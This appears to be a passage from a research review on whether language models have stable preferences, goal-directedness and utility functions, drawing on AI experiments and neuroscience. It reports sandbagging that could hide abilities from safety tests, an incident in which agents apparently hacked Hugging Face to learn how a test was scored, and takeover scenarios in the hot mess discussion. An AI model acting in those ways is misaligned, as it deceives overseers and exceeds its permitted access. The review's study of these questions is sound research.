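Picking one of the three actions at random would match a third of the decisions. When GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, its estimates of how bad each outcome would be predicted its decisions less accurately than that. The models often exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. Showing them a specific case before asking for their estimates didn't reliably help.

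The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match these very decisions. Some of the consistency is also easy to achieve, since in some settings the models almost always deferred, and any low enough cost of deferring explains that. Even so, the costs were informative beyond the decisions used to fit them. Yamin and colleagues told the models to use particular costs and predicted how much each instruction would improve the decisions, as measured by those costs. The predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers replaced the requested costs with the costs implied by the new decisions.

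Those figures differ because the models followed the instructions imperfectly. Their implied costs usually moved in the right direction but often undershot or overshot the target. Even for GPT-5 with high reasoning, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings.

The models departed from expected utility in a more basic way when the prompt included a probability. An expected-utility maximiser who learns a probability would revise her beliefs but keep the same costs. The models instead became more decisive, as though the cost of deferring had risen, even when the probability was their own earlier estimate. When Yamin and colleagues supplied the true probability and predicted the improvement on the assumption that costs stayed fixed, their predictions correlated with the results at −0.26. Allowing the costs to change raised the correlation to 0.75. A utility function that describes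 a model's decisions well under one prompt can therefore fail when the only change to the prompt is an added probability.

### Preferences in social dilemmas

Decisions that affect other people test whether preferences carry over between settings. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had three open models of about 30 billion parameters play three games with a scripted partner. In one, players contributed to a public good. In another, they had to contribute enough to avoid the risk of a shared loss. In the third, they drew on a common resource that could run out. The researchers described a model's preferences with one utility function for all three:

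$$U = w_1\,\big(a P + (1 - a) M\big) + w_2 E - w_3\,|M - P|$$

*M* is the model's own money, *P* is its partner's and *E* is the effect on the environment. *a* measures altruism, from 0 for a player who counts only her own money to 1 for one who counts only her partner's. The three weights *w* cover money, the environment and inequality, in that order. Abels and colleagues estimated these weights together with several ways a player can fail to act on them, including short-sighted planning, repeating the last move and choosing at random. This joint estimate predicted new choices better than estimating the weights alone and assuming near-perfect play.

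They also gave the models fifteen choice tasks of the kind behavioural economists use to measure people's concern for others and for the environment. When not told what to value, all three models weighed their own money and their partner's about equally in these tasks. In the games, their altruism was close to zero.

Suppose that in the public goods game each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to her and 0.8 to her partner. If only money matters, contributing raises her utility when her altruism, *a*, is above about 0.43. A model with the altruism measured in the choice tasks, about 0.5, should contribute, while one with an altruism of zero should keep everything. Two of the models, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, kept far more for themselves than the choice tasks predicted. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, since all the models also earned more for themselves than predicted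 in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

How a task presents the options may be part of the explanation. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits in simple allocation games, but their choices shifted when the researchers masked the social context. Context also affects choices that don't involve a partner. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to pick a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure as when it suggested a practical purpose. Some of that shift is sensible, because what someone should buy depends partly on what it is for.

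A model's choices in one game predicted its choices in another better than the choice tasks did. Abels and colleagues gave the models 24 different sets of priorities, written as personas, and fitted the utility function and the errors to each persona's choices in one game. They then predicted its choices in another game without refitting. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as a benchmark calculated from the instructions on the assumption that the model followed them perfectly. Estimates of how much a persona valued money and the environment also matched more closely between games than between games and choice tasks.

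Much of this consistency probably comes from the personas. If a prompt tells a model to care only about the environment in both games, its choices in one will help predict its choices in the other. The result is good evidence that models follow assigned priorities across settings, but weaker evidence that they have stable priorities of their own. Even the effects of assigned priorities differed between the games. For models told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on it was 0.985 in the game about a shared loss and 0.423 in the game about a common resource. Each game and persona had only one wording, so the experiment could not show how much the estimates depend on phrasing.

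### Measuring the pursuit of a given goal

If assigned priorities matter this much, it is worth measuring how fully a model pursues a goal that someone has given it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a score. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' test, which gives a yes or no, their measure comes in degrees. It has three steps:

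1. Choose a goal, written as a utility function, and list every average level of success that an agent could have.
2. For each level, find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Take whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's behaviour, and measure how much better it does than random guessing.

They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

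$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\ln \pi'(a_t \mid o_t) - \ln \frac{1}{n_t}\Big)\Big]$$

The agent's actual policy is *π*, and *π′* stands for any of the policies from step 2. At decision *t*, the agent observes *o*ₜ and picks action *a*ₜ from *n*ₜ options.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse's behavior also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, and an agent always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect.

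A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the location of the cheese predicts the mouse's behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. Scores also depend on the number of decisions, since more decisions can provide more evidence. A perfect mouse that faced ten such choices would score 6.9.

The measure does not distinguish between trying to reach a goal and succeeding. A mouse with poor eyesight that always tries to reach the cheese might get there 80% of the time. A sharp-eyed mouse that heads for the cheese 60% of the time and otherwise wanders at random might do the same. Both score 0.19, though only the sharp-eyed mouse could do better by trying more often.

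### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow. They define goal-directedness as

$$GD = \frac{E[R] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{able}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

where *R* is the model's result on a task, *R*_random is the result of acting at random, and *R*_able is the result of using its abilities to the full. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, even if that was not very well.

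The tasks involved toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. A single reading of a 7.5 cm block is typically off by 0.75 cm, and the average of nine readings by 0.25 cm.

Everitt and colleagues first tested what a model could do by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They recorded its errors and simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block that well. With four blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but its towers average 15.9 cm, it has gained 0.9 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5.

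In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers, or do all the tasks together. To test whether the model could keep to its plan while building, the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both still seemed slightly below it on tasks that required measuring. Models often took too few measurements. Models that estimated a block's height fairly well when that was their only task did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts improved it only somewhat.

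Zhou and Ackerman's result supports the same conclusion, because the models wrote better when the prompt asked for effort and so had been leaving some ability unused. The two results don't conflict over how much encouragement helps, since a version can win 77% of comparisons by being slightly better most of the time.

Stopping early can be sensible if each measurement is a burden, just as the resource-rational account says it can be sensible for a traveller to stop searching for a cheaper hotel room. But the prompt set no penalty for measuring, so any such burden came from the model's side. A more serious objection is that combining several skills may itself be a skill. A model that fails to combine them may be unable to do so, in which case the measure would count a limit of ability as a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues report that the shortfall differs from the general decline in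 performance as a model's context grows longer, which rules out one version of this objection.

The models in this experiment are also old. Everitt and colleagues ran it in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the program's replies instead of waiting for them. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how goal-directed the models of late 2026 are. The method remains useful because it can distinguish a model that has become more capable from one that uses more of its existing capability.

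A high goal-directedness score is not always desirable. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. The delivery robot that refuses to cross a private garden would likewise score below 1 on delivery speed.

### Keeping a goal over a long run

A model can pursue a goal well at first but lose it over a long task, which researchers call goal drift. Rauno Arike and colleagues measured this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) by giving agents a goal at the start and then exposing them to competing objectives as they worked. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. But all the models drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns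 in the accumulated text.

One would expect that tendency in a system first trained to continue documents. Once the record of an agent's work contains many actions that serve another objective, more such actions are a likely continuation. If a long series of emergency orders filled the notes at the shop that orders its stock through a language model, the model might keep placing emergency orders after the shortage had ended, without having acquired any preference for them.

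Drift is a separate problem from failing to cope with harmless changes to a task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model that had to reach a target on a grid performed about equally well when the task was changed without making it harder or easier. An agent can pass that test at the start of a run and still drift later.

### Assigned tasks and a model's own preferences

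Kenton and colleagues' idea of changing the consequences and watching for a response helps to distinguish a model that pursues an assigned task from one that has its own preferences. The first should behave differently when its instructions change, while the second should also respond when the task stays the same but the results matter more or less to it. Zhou and Ackerman found that asking for more effort had a large effect, but they detected no effect from offering a preferred outcome.

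Suppose the shop's model ranks tea above coffee whenever someone asks. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that it would still stock both with equal care if the owner told it to. Slama and colleagues' results suggest that it would recommend tea if she asked which of the two to promote. Its preference would therefore matter mainly when her instructions left the choice open. But Abels and colleagues' experiments suggest that the ranking might not hold when the model negotiates with a supplier.

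The aversion to harmful causes comes closest to a preference that competes with an assigned task. The prompt asked for good work, but the models did worse work because it would fund a harmful cause. Developers probably instilled this aversion, so it is the model's own only in the sense that it doesn't depend on the prompt. Still, it shows that training can produce a concern that lowers a model's performance without leading it to refuse openly. Such deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be dangerous if it served an aim that developers had not intended, for example by hiding a model's abilities from safety tests.

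A model with only weak preferences of its own can still cause harm while pursuing a task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test was scored. An aim like that arises from the task even if nobody assigns it, so asking the agents beforehand to rank charities or nationalities would probably not have revealed it.

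## Is a utility function computed inside brains or networks?

Choices in one situation don't reliably predict choices in another, partly because different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a monkey can press four levers that give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and after enough practice it always presses the third. It may have learned how much juice each lever gives, or practice may only have strengthened its tendency to press the third.

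| | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 | Lever 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops of juice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| What a learner of values stores | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| What a learner of tendencies stores | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As long as all four levers work, an observer can't tell the two learners apart. If the third lever breaks, the learner of values goes straight to the fourth, but the learner of tendencies has to start again, because nothing it has stored favours the fourth lever over the first. The example is based on one in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) by Hayden and Niv, who doubt that brains routinely compute values at all.

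Here, a system computes a utility function if it assigns each option a number on a common scale and uses those numbers to choose. Neuroscientists have searched for such numbers in brains for decades, and their disputes help in judging the newer evidence from networks.

### Value signals in the brain

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that some neurons in monkeys track the value of what is on offer. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to it, and both juices can go on one scale. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe the three types of neuron in that study:

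- Offer value cells tracked the value of one particular juice on offer.
- Chosen value cells tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose.
- Taste cells indicated which juice it chose, regardless of the amount.

The activity of the value cells did not depend on which side a juice appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it, so the cells tracked the value of the juices rather than of the movements. Brain scans of people suggest that the scale covers very different goods. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) describes evidence that the same regions track the value of money, food and attractive faces.

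A utility function must also assign an option the same number whatever the alternatives are. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, reported that some neurons meet this requirement. A cell that tracked the value of apple juice responded to it the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. Anyone who chooses by comparing such fixed values will have transitive preferences.

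However, the cells adjust to the range of values the monkey has recently been offered. Suppose a cell fires at most 20 spikes a second. If offers range from 0 to 2 drops, each drop adds 10 spikes a second, but if they range from 0 to 10 drops, each adds only 2. A rate of 10 spikes a second can then mean one drop or five. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that changing the range does not change monkeys' preferences, so some later stage of the decision must correct for the rescaling.

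An experiment from 1999 had found a stronger dependence on the alternative. Neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv conclude that the neurons encode relative preference, which is the result of a comparison rather than an input to it. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute the finding to rescaling.

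These explanations predict different results when the alternative changes from one trial to the next. A relative code should change at once, whereas full rescaling seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. The result for apple juice favours rescaling. But Hayden and Niv point to recordings in which two offers appeared one after the other, and the response to the later offer tracked the difference in value between them.

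### The case against a common scale

Hayden and Niv accept that people can work out what something is worth when they need to, but deny that the brain does this by default. Attention, the vigour of a movement and the likelihood of choosing an option all tend to increase with value, so a neuron whose activity correlates with value may encode one of these instead.

A neuron that fires more as value rises may encode only which option is present. If an experiment uses three rewards, some neurons that identify the rewards will happen to fire most for the best and least for the worst. This would explain why other neurons in the region fire less as value rises, and why most show no relationship with value.

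Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Suppose a monkey has learned that one picture means 0.05 ml of juice and another means 0.1 ml. Two copies of the first picture should then produce the same value signal as one copy of the second, even if the monkey has never seen the two copies together. They knew of no experiment that had run this test.

A honeybee swarm choosing a nest site shows how a signal can track value without anything having calculated that value. Sites differ on about 20 features, but each scout checks only three or four, and not very accurately. A scout that finds a good enough site advertises it to the others, and the sites compete for supporters until one wins. A scientist who counted each site's supporters would find more for better sites, although no bee had weighed all of a site's features.

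People may also choose piecemeal. Under the priority heuristic, one rule that Hayden and Niv discuss, a person compares gambles one feature at a time and stops as soon as a feature decides the choice. This rule reproduces the Allais paradox and other anomalies without assigning an overall value to either gamble.

Hayden and Niv's alternative for choices that people learn by trial and error is policy learning, which strengthens or weakens tendencies to act, as in the table of levers. They cite a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which participants learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward and, separately, which of two others was less likely to bring a penalty. Participants then chose between options from different pairs.

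Suppose the worse of the rewarding options pays €1 a quarter of the time, and the better of the penalising options costs €1 a quarter of the time. On average the rewarding option gains 25 cents and the penalising option loses 25 cents, yet people tended to choose the penalising one. They had learned to reject the rewarding option and pick the penalising one within their original pairs, and these habits persisted when the two were offered together. A learner that recorded how each option compared with the average for its pair would make the same mistake, so the result is stronger evidence against values on a common scale than against stored values in general.

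### Changing the brain to test what drives choice

Even a perfect correlation between a neuron's activity and value would not show that the neuron influences choices. Researchers can test for influence by damaging, silencing or stimulating the brain region that contains the neuron.

According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex adjust their choices much less than other monkeys after eating their fill of one food. People with damage there make more circular choices between foods than matched controls do. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values. But the damage might also make people choose more randomly, which would produce circular choices too.

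In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) found that applying a weak current to this region in monkeys disrupted the comparison of the offers' values without altering the values themselves. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the region takes part in choosing.

Other interventions had less effect. One 2018 paper is titled *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*. Its result is compatible with Padoa-Schioppa and Cai's view, which gives the main role to the central part of the region. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) report that animals do not need the region for simple choices between options whose value they have experienced directly, which is harder to reconcile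 with that view. Miller, Botvinick and Brody conclude that value signals in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning rather than choice. A signal can therefore record value without directly contributing to the choice being studied.

### Habit and planning in the two-step task

Even a brain that assigns values may do so in more than one way. Psychologists distinguish habit (model-free learning), which repeats actions that have led to reward, from planning (model-based learning), which uses a model of what each action leads to. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task in which habit and planning lead to different choices.

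Each of the 17 participants played about 200 rounds. In a simplified description, a round has these steps:

1. The participant picks the left or the right symbol.
2. The left symbol leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow one 30% of the time. For the right symbol, the odds are reversed.
3. She picks one of two symbols on that screen, and may win money.

The odds of getting each screen never change, but the chances of winning drift slowly, so she has to keep learning. Suppose she picks left, gets the yellow screen, which is unlikely after left, and wins. Habit makes her more likely to pick left again, because left led to a win. Planning makes her more likely to pick right, because yellow now looks better and right leads there more often.

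| What happened after picking left | Habit | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Left becomes more likely | Left becomes more likely |
| Unusual screen, win | Left becomes more likely | Left becomes less likely |
| Usual screen, no win | Left becomes less likely | Left becomes less likely |
| Unusual screen, no win | Left becomes less likely | Left becomes more likely |

Numbers make the conflict clearer. Suppose all the options start with a value of 0.5, and the win raises the value of the yellow screen to 0.7. The planner's new values are

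$$\begin{aligned} \text{left} &= 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.56 \\ \text{right} &= 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.64 \end{aligned}$$

Habit raises the value of left to 0.7 and leaves right at 0.5. The two processes now rank the options in opposite orders, although the starting values and events were the same for both.

A win made participants more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the effect also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen, as planning predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the habit and planning values, the median weight was 61% on habit and 39% on planning. With those weights, left is worth about 0.65 in the example and right about 0.55, so the participant would tend to pick left again, though less strongly than from habit alone.

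Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that researchers had linked to habit learning, reflected both habit and planning, although they had expected it to reflect habit alone. The signal reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. This suggests that the brain combines the two kinds of value rather than keeping them in separate systems.

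Later work casts doubt on this mixture of planning and habit. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that people who received more detailed instructions planned almost all the time, with little or no sign of simple habit. They also showed that a pure planner who misunderstands the task can look like a mixture of the two. Some of the apparent habit in the original experiment may therefore have been planning with a wrong model of the task.

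The original task also gave people little reason to plan, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) mentions. Resource-rational analysis would predict that people rely on habit if planning takes effort and barely improves their winnings. The weights of 61% and 39% are therefore a poor guide to how much people plan in general, and how a person chooses may change with what she has been told.

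### Maps and plans inside a language model

Researchers can record everything inside an artificial network and alter any part of it, which should make questions about mechanism easier to answer. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested a model's behaviour and examined its internals in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, as it moved through square grids towards a goal. The model received each grid as text and chose one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

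Every move the model made on open grids was on a shortest route, compared with about two-thirds of its moves in the most maze-like grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model was responding to the structure of the task and had not just learned to favour, say, moving right.

In a more revealing test, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door blocking its way, and it reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the model still collected the now-useless key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that departed from a shortest route, 75% went towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, the model took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time.

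Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training text. The instructions may have contributed, since they explained how keys and doors work even when there was no door. In either case, assuming that the model wants to reach the goal in as few steps as possible predicts most of its moves, but not its attraction to keys.

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the network's activations. A linear probe identified only 39% of squares correctly on grids 11 squares wide, while a small neural network identified about 76%. The more powerful probe may be extracting a map that the linear one can't, but it may also be computing part of the map itself.

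The resulting map typically placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. Its accuracy fell from about 75% to 60% after the model had written out its reasoning.

If the model acts on this map, some of its wrong moves on the real grid might be right on the map. On average, 58% of them were. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a random wrong move will sometimes be right on a slightly different grid. The real grid also explained the model's moves better overall, with about 87% of moves optimal on it and 82.5% optimal on the reconstructed map. The network must therefore have used information that the map lacked.

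Other probes tried to recover the model's next ten moves all at once.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe gets the next move right | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| More accurate probe for the first four moves together | | ✓ |
| More accurate probe for the first five moves together | ✓ | |

Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat because moving down a corridor means repeating the same move. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to read from the activations, but the rest of the route harder to read.

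### Decoding a plan and changing it

To check whether the model uses the information that the probes found, Arghal and colleagues took pairs of grids that required different moves and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying activations from a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying them from all layers at once always did.

The success with all layers doesn't show that the model uses the map the probes found. Copying every layer at the words that describe the grid is much like showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer is much like copying the answer. The failures don't show that the map is unused either, because several layers may hold the same information, and changing one would leave it intact in the others.

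Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The network learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves.

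For each square of the board, linear probes could predict the direction from which the network would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, which gave it more time to compute.

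To test whether the plans affected the network's behavior, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to walk, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They altered the activations so that the probes would output "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made similar changes to the activations in random directions.

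| Layer they changed | Long walk | Long walk, random change | Long push | Long push, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between directions, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to divert the network. But changes based on the probes worked much better in every layer. The network also appeared to form a new plan around the change, which is good evidence that the plans guide its moves.

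This network is an unusually easy case. Its layers have the same grid shape as the board, so information about a square sits at the matching position. The network also runs several rounds of internal computation before each move. A language model has no such layout, and it can also plan in the text it writes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found short-range planning inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features that represented possible rhymes were active before it began the second line. In one example, the planned word was "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for a different word, the model often wrote a sensible line ending in that word. The model had therefore chosen the end of the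 line in advance and used it to choose the words before it.

### From plans to utilities

These interventions changed what a network was going to do, but not how it ranked outcomes. Bush and colleagues say that to plan, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and act on the results. A utility function would be part of the evaluation step, where their evidence is weakest. This evidence consists mainly of examples in which the network dropped a blocked route for a longer one, or sent a box to a different target. A network could do this by checking whether a route works, without any common scale for trading off outcomes.

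The closest candidates for utilities inside a language model are the quantities that Mazeika and colleagues' probes recovered from Llama. Researchers could test them by shifting the activations in the direction that the probe associates with a higher utility for one outcome, such as receiving a kayak. If the network chooses by comparing utilities, it should then choose the kayak more often over every alternative, by amounts that the fitted model predicts. It should also choose gambles with the kayak as a prize more often, and give the kayak more often as an answer to open questions. If only the answers to "A or B?" questions change, the probe has identified something that affects those answers, but not a utility function that the network uses in general.

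## Does coherence grow with capability?

How far findings about the insides of today's networks apply to later systems depends on whether coherence grows with capability. If it does, as Omohundro and Arbital predict, the imperfect fit of current models is weak evidence about their successors, and theorists have good reason to study utility maximisers now. If it doesn't, a system could become far more capable than people and still pursue no single goal. Tests of stated preferences have given conflicting results about the trend. Other researchers have looked for it in how models fail and in how long they can keep working.

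### The hot mess theory

Contrary to the usual prediction, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. People seem to be the smartest creatures, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage their own plans. He argues that when language models do something unexpected, they are almost never following a clear goal of their own. Their mistakes are poorly conceived and depend on small details of the prompt or on chance. He adds that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a severe constraint, which should be harder for a more complex system to satisfy.

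On this view, the failures of advanced AI would resemble industrial accidents more than a takeover. People would also have more warning, because an incoherent system would misbehave visibly throughout its development, while a coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until that goal conflicted with people's interests.

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning, without telling them his hypothesis. Four of them together listed 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, including one of those four, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities that the first group judged more intelligent were the ones the second group judged less coherent.

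Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because he had phrased the question in three ways. He asked how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". These questions can have different answers, since a woman who paints, climbs and repairs clocks has no single goal, but her hobbies needn't undermine one another. Raters may also mistake their own ignorance for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein says crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only look less so because people understand fewer of their actions.

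A reply in the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that incoherence does not make an AI safe, because an agent can harm another without planning more coherently than its victim. For example, people kill amoebas when they pour bleach down a drain, even if amoebas are more coherent than people.

Sohl-Dickstein anticipated part of this. He suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while an agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently has an effective capability of 30. The second agent is much more dangerous, even though it is less coherent.

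### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and several colleagues replaced the raters' judgements with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to a model many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

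Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their average. Error incoherence is the share of the model's error that comes from variance, or variation between runs.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
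| 6, 14, 8, 12 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 9.9, 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

A model that always answers 12 seems to be aiming at the wrong target, while one that answers 6, 14, 8 and 12 misses differently each time. The model in the last row is almost perfect but gets the highest possible score, because the score is a share of the model's error and doesn't depend on how large that error is.

For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues counted a passed test as 1 and a failed test as 0, with 1 as the target. If a model passes a test in a fraction *q* of its runs, its error on that test is 1 − *q* and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so its error incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is *q*. A more reliable model can therefore score as more incoherent. For example, a model that never passes scores 0, while one that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9.

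The measure is more informative when two models succeed equally often. Given two tests, one model might always pass the first and always fail the second, while another model passes each test half the time. Both models have a 50% pass rate, but the error incoherence is 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They did the research in summer 2025, so these models are several generations old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times.

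The clearest result is that every model's errors were more incoherent on questions it reasoned about for longer. Error incoherence also rose with the number of actions in the programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to one question about disconnection on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. To test this, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the longer attempts had much higher error incoherence.

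This comparison controls for differences in question difficulty, but critics have offered another explanation. There may be a plausible short argument for only one or two of the four answers to a question, while a long argument can be made to support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers regardless of who or what was reasoning, so the pattern could come from the questions rather than the models.

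Longer reasoning by itself probably doesn't make errors more incoherent. When the researchers instructed models to reason for longer, error incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

Averaging several answers also helps. If a model's answers have a variance of 10, averages of ten independent answers have a variance of 1. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, using averages of up to 32 answers. Averaging doesn't correct a model that always answers 12. It is also hard to use when a model acts in the world, because an action such as deleting a customer's files can't be undone and averaged with others.

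### Larger models

The effect of model size depends on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

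Variance can make up a larger share of the error in larger models even if those models are less erratic. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, of which 40% is variance, and a large model has an error of 1, of which 70% is variance. Variance falls from 4 to 0.7, while squared bias falls faster, from 6 to 0.3. Larger Qwen3 models improved in roughly this way on the hardest questions.

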